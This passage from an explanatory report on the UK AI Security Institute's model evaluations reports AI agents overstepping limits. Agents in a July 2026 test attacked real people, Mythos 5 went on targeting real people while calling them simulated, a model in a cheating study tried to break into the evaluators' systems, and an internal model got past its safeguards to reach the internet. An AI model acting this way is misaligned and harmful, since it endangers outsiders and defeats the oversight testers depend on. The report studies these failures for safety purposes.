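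AISI accepted that some of its own decisions had contributed:

- It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and did not reconsider this quickly enough as models improved.
- It had no live monitoring designed for the test. The activity began on 25 July, and the security team's general monitoring detected it on 28 July.
- In a number of runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules.
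- The technical report, as Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes it, adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online.

AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. This was common practice among testers, as was open internet access. Staff contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it.

Faulty instructions can make scores less reliable, because a broken task can lower the score of a model that obeys the rules and raise the score of one that cheats successfully. The most extreme case in AISI's cheating study also involved a task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, setting off a security alert. Faulty instructions do not fully explain the July incident, however, because some agents behaved this way even though they had what they needed to solve the task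 properly.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the three changes it had promised and could resume most of its testing. It had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the British government and public on cyber-attacks, supported the work. AISI had also said that staff would have to justify internet access rather than grant it by default, and that it would add checks that each task could be solved in the intended way.

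Tighter controls could lower scores by keeping agents from looking things up and downloading tools, which a real attacker can do. AISI wants to keep its tests realistic while it limits the agents' access. It could estimate the effect on scores by running an older, less capable model on the same range under the old and new controls.

Two weeks later, American agencies recommended similar precautions in their voluntary practices for such incidents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that they want agents to reach only approved addresses, through a monitored gateway. AISI's July test would not have met this recommendation. The agencies also suggest canaries, hidden markers that reveal when an agent has gone out of bounds, and say that an organisation's senior leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk before a test restarts.

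It was still unclear whether the agents had known they were dealing with real people. If Mythos 5 had sincerely believed everyone involved was simulated, the incident would be mainly a failure of test design. On 23 October, AISI (2026) published an investigation of this question and Anthropic published a separate analysis.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. According to The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, they gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, but the model attacked just as often. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked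 directly, that attacking would harm real people.

The model often argued, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated, but its faulty arguments never led it to conclude that they were real. If it had just been confused, it would presumably have made both mistakes. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards a conclusion that lets the model carry on with its task.

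Anthropic replayed the original run from a particular point. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The difference is large, but 83% is not the rate to expect in an ordinary test, because each replay started from a situation that had already led to an attack. Anthropic also said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

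Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, though less marked than in Mythos 5. In September the AI Security Institute had reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This seems right, because a tester who accepted that explanation would be relying on the model's reasoning, which the investigation had found to be the least trustworthy part of the record.

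### When several institutes run the same test

A second institute can catch mistakes that the first missed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has held three joint testing exercises for this purpose. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and found that small differences in method could affect the results. The second, in February 2025, covered ten languages and showed that models' safeguards and the reliability of automated graders varied.

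The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. AISI led the work on cyber-attacks, and Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore's part tested two models in nine languages. It examined how safely models behaved as agents and how well models could judge the behaviour of other agents. Because methods for testing agents were so new, the participants concentrated on problems of method rather than on the models' scores. The exercise is therefore more useful for designing an agent test than for judging whether a published score would hold up elsewhere.

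If two institutes run the same tasks with the same grader and get the same score, a mistake by one team probably didn't produce it. But a leaked answer, an impossible task or a grader that is too lenient would affect both institutes equally. To catch those errors, the second institute needs its own tasks for the same skill, or at least its own grader.

When two institutes' results disagree, the difference is hard to interpret if each has made only a few runs. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of finishing a cyber range, and two institutes each give it ten attempts under identical conditions. Their totals will differ by three or more completions about 26% of the time by chance. The institutes need enough runs to show that a gap is unlikely to be due to chance before they look for a difference in method. They can then exchange one component at a time, such as the scaffold or the grader, until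 the results agree.

In 2026 the Network's members agreed more about simpler tests than about tests of agents. In February the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a post on points of consensus and open questions from a recent meeting. Members met again in Seoul to continue setting out good practice, but the Network left agent tests to other documents when it issued its guide in July. AISI published its post on the Seoul meeting on 23 July, and the agents in its own test began to act against real people two days later.

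## Reporting results to developers, ministers and the public

Once testers trust a result, they must decide whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave the new institute (AISI) the mission of minimising surprise "from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The public learned little of AISI's findings in its first two years. AISI said in December 2025 that it had shared them mainly within government and with AI companies.

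### Who hears, and when

The developer needs results early and in the most detail, because only it can fix an unreleased model. If testers find a way around the safeguards, the company's engineers need the exact prompts to reproduce the attack, but publishing those prompts would be dangerous. The unpublished testing agreements may specify how quickly AISI must report to a developer and whether the developer can demand cuts before AISI publishes. Anthropic, by contrast, has publicly said that it has no veto over METR's findings.

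A worrying result from AISI probably has to pass through only one or two people to reach the prime minister. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also advised Keir Starmer, then the prime minister, on AI. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, and by September Burnham had given Narayan, the AI minister, a seat at the Cabinet table, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*.

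Security agencies need to know what an attacker could do with a model and how to defend against it. The AI Security Institute lists work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on how defenders can use advanced AI.

Kyle told Parliament in February 2025 that AISI would share its research with Britain's allies (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The American centre gets some results directly because the two institutes test certain models together. Narayan told Reuters that only Britain and the United States had access to frontier models before release, according to ITPro's *Reports*. If he is right, other governments depend on what these two countries choose to share for early warning.

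Members of Parliament have had more difficulty getting access to AISI. In his 2025 letter, Kyle promised to keep both Houses informed about AISI's work. A parliamentary committee later sought evidence from AISI for an inquiry into AI and the future of the workforce. In September 2026 the committee complained, in a letter published by the UK Parliament, that AISI had left its request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI then offered a date when members would be away for the party conferences. AISI was dealing with its July testing incident for much of that time, which may explain the delay. The delay still matters because committees are among the few bodies that can question AISI's directors in public.

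The public hears last, after delays that vary a great deal:

| What AISI published | Time before the public could read it |
|---|---|
| Letter to the prime minister, November 2026 | 1 day after the date on the letter |
| Assessment of Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7 days after the model's release |
| Report on its own testing incident, August 2026 | 7 days after AISI discovered the incident |
| Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour, October 2026 | 87 days after AISI discovered the incident |
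| Trends Report, December 2025 | Up to about two years after the earliest tests |

Fast reporting matters most when somebody can still act on the result, as Moonshot could before it published Kimi K3's weights. Identifying a trend requires results from many models, so some delay is unavoidable. But if a result goes unpublished for two years, people outside government and the companies get no warning from it during that time.

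### Disclosing the July incident

AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, and AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August in a short account and a technical report.

A week is quick for an institute that had to review 122 runs, but AISI could hardly have kept the incident secret, because its agents had approached outsiders and it had reported the matter to two British authorities. The investigation published in October is better evidence of openness. AISI published evidence that confusion did not fully explain Mythos 5's attacks, although it could have attributed the incident only to faulty instructions and missing monitoring. The evidence was embarrassing for Anthropic, whose cooperation AISI needs.

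Publishing in two stages was sensible because other testers who gave agents open internet access could check their own systems in August. If AISI had waited until it understood the model's behaviour, those testers would have lost more than eleven weeks.

### Naming the model

AISI does not name models in the Trends Report. It combined its findings on more than 30 models to show general trends, as techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) explains. AISI named Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in later posts.

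Leaving models unnamed hurts buyers the most. A hospital choosing a chatbot would want to know which system held out against AISI's red-teamers for hours and which for minutes, but the Trends Report names neither. Without knowing which model was tested, researchers can't rerun the test or compare the result with the developer's claims. A developer with weak safeguards also avoids the embarrassment that might have led it to improve them.

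Withholding model names can be justified despite these drawbacks. Reporting a general trend doesn't require naming any one model, and a company may give testers better access if it doesn't expect a public ranking. Naming a model with a known flaw in its safeguards also helps attackers find that flaw. This last problem is temporary, because AISI could withhold the name until the developer has had time to fix the flaw, as security researchers routinely do with ordinary software.

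A result that names the model attracts much more attention, but its caveats tend to get less of that attention than the result itself. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* explained in the body of the article, but not in the headline, that AISI had tested the model under controlled conditions, with explicit instructions and access to the target system. Naming a model can also flatter its developer. If a post reports that a model is exceptionally good at hacking, a bank's security team will read it as a warning, but some customers will read it as praise from a government laboratory.

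The case for naming a model in published results is strong once the model is public and its developer has fixed any urgent weakness, because withholding the name then mainly protects the developer's reputation.

### Withholding the method

AISI cannot publish everything about how it tests. A full description of a test on growing a virus might help someone grow one, and question sets have to stay private to remain useful. But without seeing the tasks, outsiders cannot find marking errors or impossible questions, so they have to trust the institute, much as ministers once had to trust the companies.

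Because AISI's petunia task involves a harmless plant, Pencharz and colleagues could publish the task, the rubric and the autograder's mistakes. Readers can use these to judge how far to trust the same kind of autograder on a dangerous subject. AISI also releases much of its testing software for free, so anyone can examine it, even if the most sensitive tasks stay private.

Some omissions are harder to defend on security grounds. Publishing the success rates missing from AISI's study of virus-recovery protocols would not help anyone handle a virus, and neither would naming the companies that refused fine-tuning access. These details might upset a developer or complicate a simple message, but those are weaker reasons than security for leaving them out.

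For tasks that must remain secret, AISI could let a few security-cleared outsiders inspect them and publish their opinion of the method. A partner institute could do the same, provided it was free to publish criticism. The public would still have to trust the inspectors, but an error would go unnoticed only if both AISI and the inspectors missed it.

### Findings or advice

When AISI published the Trends Report, its parent department, DSIT, wrote in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the report was "not intended to make policy recommendations". Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* also noted this limit. The same idea was behind the institute's renaming in February 2025. Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that AISI's staff were scientists,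 not politicians, "nor should they be".

Staying out of policy protects the tester's credibility. If AISI argued for a licensing law and then announced that a model was dangerous, opponents of the law would suspect it of picking evidence to support the law. Companies might also be less open with a tester that was campaigning to regulate them.

A minister who learns only that a model finished a cyber range in three of ten attempts can't tell whether to warn hospitals, delay a government contract or do nothing. Someone has to interpret the result before the minister can make a decision, and the people who ran the test know best which conclusions it supports. If they say nothing, officials who understand the result less well will interpret it instead.

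By the end of 2026, AISI had moved some way towards giving advice. It was preparing voluntary standards that recommended how developers should behave. Its directors had also gone beyond reporting test results by sending the prime minister a judgement about the future.

### The letter of November 2026

AISI's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, wrote Burnham a four-page letter dated 29 November. The prime minister's office published it the next afternoon. The office said Burnham had asked AISI to publish the letter, so he decided that the public should see the advice he received. Ministers could presumably keep another letter private.

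The directors wrote mainly about companies' growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI. They think this could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027, according to Inc. Russia. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as writing that the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable one with no human involvement and that system builds the next, "has come a lot closer in recent months".

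*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as knowing of no method that ensures a model "consistently acts as its developers intend". They also saw no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. This means that nobody has shown the techniques will work, which is a weaker claim than saying they will fail.

Combining the two claims, the directors believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain". Inc. Russia lists what they thought might slow progress, namely shortages of computing power and new training data, and models' inability to interpret ambiguous results. This inability could matter a lot because research is full of ambiguous results. A model that runs a thousand experiments overnight saves less time if a person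 has to interpret them.

### How much rests on the developers' figures

AISI drew on three years of its own research, but much of the evidence about automation came from the companies. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work under human supervision in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that AI had a substantial part in over 90% of the work. It had not recorded any case of AI developing a new model fully autonomously. OpenAI supplied the estimate of how much work each researcher's agents do in a day. It also estimated that its research agents' usage in September, at the prices it charges customers, was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting pay in shares.

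The cost comparison measures how much researchers use agents, and usage can grow faster than useful research. Suppose a researcher earns £10,000 a month in cash and uses agents that would cost a customer £20,000. OpenAI may spend far less than that to run them, and the figure would be the same even if the researcher threw away half of what the agents produced.

Anthropic's 26% has a different weakness: the company used its own models to make the ratings, as it noted in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large for generous rating alone to explain, if Anthropic rated both months in the same way, but the exact percentage is less certain.

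The directors acknowledged that a good part of their statistics came from developers' internal estimates. Ya Libnan reports that the leading laboratories all issued warnings within hours of each other on 30 November. On the speed of automation, the companies' warnings are only partly independent of AISI's, because both rely on some of the same data. AISI has stronger evidence about safety techniques, because it tested safeguards itself and found a way past those of every system it tried.

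### What Burnham announced

Burnham used the letter the same day before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He read out the directors' conclusion, including the words about uncertainty. He then announced:

- a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself in the chair;
- an attempt to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the summit of the G20, the group of the largest economies, which Britain will host in November 2027;
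- four principles for the compact: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit;
- an offer to other countries to use AISI's expertise.

AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. According to Inc. Russia, its drafts will cover monitoring of frontier models, transparency about automated research, and risk management. Each developer currently decides how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders often can't check whether it stays within its own limit.

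Some measures in the government's statement were not responses to the letter. The £500 million for AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services was already in the Budget. The review of departments' cyber defences followed an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, which Burnham said AI tools had enabled.

Burnham presented the attack and the letter together, although they concern different dangers. Criminals can use today's models to break into a ministry, whether or not AI ever learns to improve itself. The evidence about the attacks was also thin at that point. Burnham told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, but IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that he gave no breakdown. Part of the rise could come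 from victims becoming quicker to suspect AI.

Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed Burnham's call for a global agreement. Critics mostly objected to the government's response and did not dispute AISI's evidence. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes Tom Ough of UnHerd, who thought the prime minister's delay reflected poorly on him. In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Stuart Harvey, head of the data company Datactic, said Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country instead of asking companies' permission.

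Harvey's criticism matters more for AISI. Under Burnham's principles, independent experts would check developers, but for now only with the companies' consent. The compact also faces an obstacle in Washington, because most of the companies concerned are American and President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, a position that WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* contrasts with Burnham's.

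### Did test results change anything?

The best evidence that developers repaired weaknesses comes from the developers themselves. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had fixed two security flaws within one business day after CAISI found them in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI also described changes it had made after AISI tested its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic wrote the same month that it had restructured part of its safeguards after government testers found a universal jailbreak. The companies had an interest in looking cooperative, but they were also admitting faults in their own products, and they described specific faults and repairs.

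Ministers' claims are usually less specific. When the Trends Report came out, Narayan said that AISI worked with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used", but did not name a case. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had used its early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to identify risks in advance, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister gave no example of a risk that anyone then removed. The roughly 40-fold rise in the time AISI needed to break safeguards does not prove that AISI's work strengthened them, because developers had their own reasons to do so and AISI's share in the improvement is unknown.

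In an open letter on 15 April 2026, the technology secretary and the security minister warned business leaders that AI models were starting to do work that had required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis 2026, *AI cyber threats*). They cited AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model, as quoted in Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses*. According to the technology journalist Quinn, they also used AISI's estimate that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every four months.

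The test results seem to have changed the urgency of the advice more than its content. The ministers told firms to follow existing official guidance, use the NCSC's services and make cybersecurity a matter for the board. Computing points out that they were repeating earlier calls to senior executives. Repeating the advice may well have been right, since installing updates promptly protects a company better whoever is attacking it. AISI's tests can't measure whether many companies acted on the letter.

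It is harder to connect AISI with any delayed or altered release. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because the model could find flaws in software, but Anthropic could see that in its own tests. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports two later decisions to slow down. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet. In November, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called a proactive step to improve security and alignment. Neither company is reported to have credited a government test.

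The American government has changed a release by direct order. A member of the House of Lords said that President Trump gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to block non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable. The order shows that a government can intervene quickly, but there is no public sign that a result from the American testing centre prompted it.

AISI may have influenced releases in private. A company that drops a feature after a tester raises concerns has little reason to announce it. Public evidence so far indicates that government tests have led to specific fixes and shaped ministers' warnings, but no one has shown that they stopped or delayed a release.

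### Can AISI afford to offend a developer?

AISI needs the companies' permission to test their unreleased models, so it has a motive to be gentle with them. Without falsifying anything, it could leave out a name, choose a milder adjective or postpone a post until the model was no longer news, and each decision would look reasonable by itself.

The UK government has other reasons to stay on good terms with developers. On the day it renamed AISI and promised a sharper focus on security, it announced an agreement with Anthropic on AI's economic opportunities. When the press reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, a Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with industry partners, including Anthropic. A regulator whose request had been refused would probably have sounded less friendly. AISI has also not said which developers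 denied it fine-tuning access, which is consistent with wanting to preserve those relationships.

AISI's 2026 publications are evidence to the contrary. It named the OpenAI and Anthropic models in its cheating study and published unflattering findings about Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. No developer would want to advertise these results, so they are stronger evidence than high scores for hacking. The companies did not end the relationship in response. AISI was testing the latest generation of models again in October, after publishing the cheating study and the findings on GPT-6 Astra.

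AISI does publish unwelcome results, so the simplest version of the objection is wrong. A subtler version is hard to test, because outsiders can't compare what AISI published with what it decided to leave out. AISI could make that comparison easier, without revealing dangerous details, by announcing before each test what it intends to publish and afterwards listing any changes a developer requested.

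Pressure can also come from a tester's own government. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) treats the White House's request for informal reports from the American centre as a threat to the centre's independence. AISI faces a similar risk because it is part of the Cabinet Office. Its directors can warn the prime minister quickly, but they work for a government that wants investment from AI companies and credit for its own policies.

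Britain has considered making AISI more independent of ministers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports of a planned bill that would have made companies' voluntary commitments binding and turned AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. In October 2025 a peer asked whether AISI would gain binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, in a written answer headed "AI Security Institute".

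By the following autumn, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) was describing AISI as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder. Narayan told Reuters he would consider regulation if it became a better way to get models tested before deployment. Arm's-length status would give AISI some protection from ministers, but AISI would still need the companies' goodwill to test their models unless Parliament also gave it a right to do so.

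## Turning separate tests into a trend

A test result shows what one model could do on one date. To estimate how fast models are improving, AISI has to put the results of many models on a common scale and fit a line through them. Using this method, it calculated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. About two months after publishing that figure, it had a much shorter estimate of the doubling time.

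### From ten attempts to one score

AISI usually has a model attempt each task ten times. A model that succeeds three times scores 0.3 on that task, and its score on the whole test is the average of its task scores. For example, a model that scores 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1 on a test with five tasks has an overall score of 0.54.

The standard error estimates how much this average would typically vary if testers had chosen other tasks of the same kind. The AI Security Institute calculates it from the standard deviation of the task scores, s, and the number of tasks, n:

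standard error = s / √n

In the example, the squared differences between the scores and 0.54 add up to 0.692. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of tasks, gives 0.173, and the square root of that is a standard deviation of 0.416. Dividing this by √5 gives a standard error of 0.19. A rough 95% interval extends two standard errors either side of 0.54, from about 0.17 to 0.91, so five tasks are far too few to measure this model.

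More attempts at the same five tasks would hardly reduce the uncertainty, because most of it comes from the large differences between tasks. The standard error would still be about 0.18 with unlimited attempts, but 0.06 with 50 tasks that varied as much.

The formula treats each task as independent evidence. If half the tasks involve the same kind of software flaw, a model that has learned to exploit it will do well on all of them, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula's estimate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* by giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones. They also used a bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly draws a new random set of task families, tasks and attempts from the existing results and recalculates the answer. They based their margin of error on the spread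 of 10,000 such answers.

### The line of best scores so far

Many charts in the Trends Report use a stepped line to show the best score any model had reached by each date. The line rises when a new model beats the record and otherwise stays level, even if the new model is much worse than the last one. A flat stretch can therefore mean either that developers released nothing or that they released several weaker models.

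Chance also raises the line. Suppose ten equally able models take the same test, and chance gives each score an error of about 2 points. The highest score will on average be about 3 points above the models' true score, so the line will rise without any progress. This is small compared with the rises of 40 points or more that AISI reported over two years, but it matters when two leading models are close.

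AISI plots each model at its first release date, but for some models released before 2025 it tested a later checkpoint. If the developer had improved the model in between, its score is too high for that date. This raises the older part of the trend line and makes the trend look too flat, so AISI warns that it may have underestimated the pace of progress in places.

A rising average can also hide tasks on which models are getting worse. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

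### The time horizon

An average score cannot rise above 100%, and it depends on how many easy tasks the test contains. METR's time horizon avoids the first problem by expressing a model's ability as a task length in human expert time. To find it, testers fit a curve to the model's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope, which sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so p is one half. Software tries different values of h and b and keeps the pair that makes the observed results most likely.

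The curve is easier to use in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^b

Take a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1. On a four-hour task its odds are 1 to 2, a success rate of 33%. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. Setting (h / t)^b equal to 4 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

t = h × 4^(−1/b)

If a model's 50% horizon is two hours, its 80% horizon is 30 minutes with a slope of 1, an hour with a slope of 2, and seven and a half minutes with a slope of one half. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.77 and 1.

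For cyber, AISI focuses on the 80% horizon. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given up to 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes and are similar to those in AISI's suite.

A model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not, as is often assumed, on how long the model can work by itself. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model with a 50% success rate may complete some tasks every time and others never. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

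METR's human experts knew little about a task before they started, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new employee could do in two hours than to what an experienced one could. In January, one of the method's main authors complained that many people overstate how precise the measurements are (METR, 2026).

### From horizons to a doubling time

Once testers have a horizon for each frontier model, they plot its logarithm against the model's release date and fit a straight line:

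ln h = a + c × date

The slope c is the growth rate, and the doubling time is ln 2 / c. If the fitted horizon rises from 15 minutes to an hour in 12 months, c is ln 4 / 12, or 0.116 per month, and the doubling time is six months. With a doubling time of D months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) in a year.

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 207 days across models released from 2019 to early 2025, with an interval from 166 to 240 days. They had more confidence in this figure than in any one model's horizon. If the tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long, but the slope of the trend line may still be right. The same applies if experts overestimate the length of every task by the same factor. The slope does change if the error factor is larger for long tasks than for short ones.

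The doubling time also depends on which years and tasks the testers include. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024. With the old tasks, the estimates were 165 days since 2023 and 109 since 2024. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models had not changed.

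A further assumption is that each doubling of the time horizon represents about the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's results for 26 models. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, instead of assuming that it rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

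This finding concerns METR's software tasks, and AISI's cyber tasks may not have the same flat stretch. AISI should check, because its Trends Report described a rise from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, which covers most of that range.

### How AISI's cyber estimate changed

The AI Security Institute (AISI) first estimated the doubling time in November 2025, at eight months for both the 50% and 80% horizons. It published the 50% estimate in its Trends Report that December. The body of the report called eight months "an estimated upper bound", meaning the true doubling time could be shorter, but the executive summary left out this qualification.

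In February 2026 AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the 80% horizon, measured from late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. By the time AISI published this estimate in May, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had far exceeded both trends. AISI gave no new doubling time, because it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

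| Date of estimate or finding | Result | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Doubling every 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| February 2026 | Doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024 | 5.9-fold |
| May 2026 | Two new models above both trends | No new estimate |

The revision makes a large difference to planning. A horizon of 30 minutes would grow to four hours in two years if it doubled every eight months, but to about 17 hours if it doubled every 4.7 months. The four-month doubling time that ministers reportedly cited in April would mean eightfold growth in a year.

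The Trends Report described progress since early 2023, while the February estimate left out everything before late 2024, so we can't conclude from the two figures that progress nearly doubled in speed between November and February. METR's doubling time fell from 131 days to 89 when it kept the same tasks and method but used a start date one year later for its trend line. The later start date may also explain some of AISI's revision. If so, progress had already sped up when AISI published the eight-month figure, but the slower early years in the data obscured the change.

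Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are better evidence of a recent acceleration because they exceeded even the faster trend. Commenting on two models' success in a new cyber range, AISI wrote on 1 December 2026 that progress since April had been "striking" and that nothing suggested the acceleration would slow down, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A range can show that a model has reached a high level, but AISI would need results from several models on one scale to calculate a new doubling time.

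### Weak points in the estimate

Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. With the usual token limit, Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth when AISI removed the limit.

Locating a model's horizon precisely on the fitted curve requires some failures. If a model fails none of the long tasks, horizons of 15 and 50 hours may fit its results almost equally well, so the upper ends of AISI's error bars for these two models are very high. Six tasks are also a small sample. By the Wilson formula, completing all six is compatible with a success rate as low as 61% on similar tasks.

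AISI has measured times for just over a third of its tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest. METR has measured times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. In March, METR (2026) compared estimates with measured times and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at eight hours might take two. The longest estimates are likely to be too high, because overestimating a task's length moves it up the list.

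In METR's data, errors in task length probably make the longest 50% horizons too long and the 80% horizons too short. AISI uses the 80% horizon, so its estimates for individual models may be too low, even if its longest tasks are shorter than they appear.

The 80% horizon is also sensitive to careless mistakes on easy tasks. METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the failures on short tasks, the curve could stay high for longer tasks and then drop more steeply.

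Giving every model the same slope would limit this effect. METR found that a shared slope predicted results on unseen tasks better than separate slopes did, and so did Nguyen and Fithian. With a shared slope, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons would be the same for every model, so both horizons would have the same doubling time. AISI's November estimates fit this pattern, with a doubling time of eight months for both.

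Although the trend is based on few models, no single model produced it. When AISI left out one model at a time, the February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to 7.6-fold to 5.3-fold growth in a year. But this check cannot detect an error that affects all the models, such as wrong task lengths, and it does not test the choice of late 2024 as the starting point.

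AISI also calculated an 80% doubling time from METR's results and got 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. METR uses its own tasks, most of them outside cyber-attacks, so the agreement makes it unlikely that a quirk of AISI's suite produced the fast growth. The agreement is weaker evidence for the exact doubling time, because both calculations use the same type of curve and many of the same models.

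None of this shows how long the trend will last. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online analysis, fitted four statistical models to METR's results. The models fit about equally well and gave similar estimates of past growth, but their forecasts were very different. AISI also says that its curve is not a prediction.

### The token budget

AISI measured the February trend with a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, so a new model couldn't score higher than an old one just by using more tokens. But that limit is now very low for a difficult attack. GPT-6.2 Astra typically used 73.1 million tokens, 29 times as many, to solve AISI's hardest cyber range, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

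A low token limit affects long tasks first. In its July 2026 study, AISI compared how long a person takes to complete each of 289 cyber and software tasks with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve it. One-minute tasks needed thousands of tokens, one-hour tasks needed millions, and week-long tasks would need billions. Token use grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. If a one-hour task needs a million tokens, a 12-hour task would need between about 6 and 12 million, so a model limited to 2.5 million would fail regardless of its skill.

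Mythos Preview completed AISI's longest tasks within that limit, so the relationship is not fixed, and newer models can need fewer tokens. But models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only when AISI allowed at least 10 million tokens.

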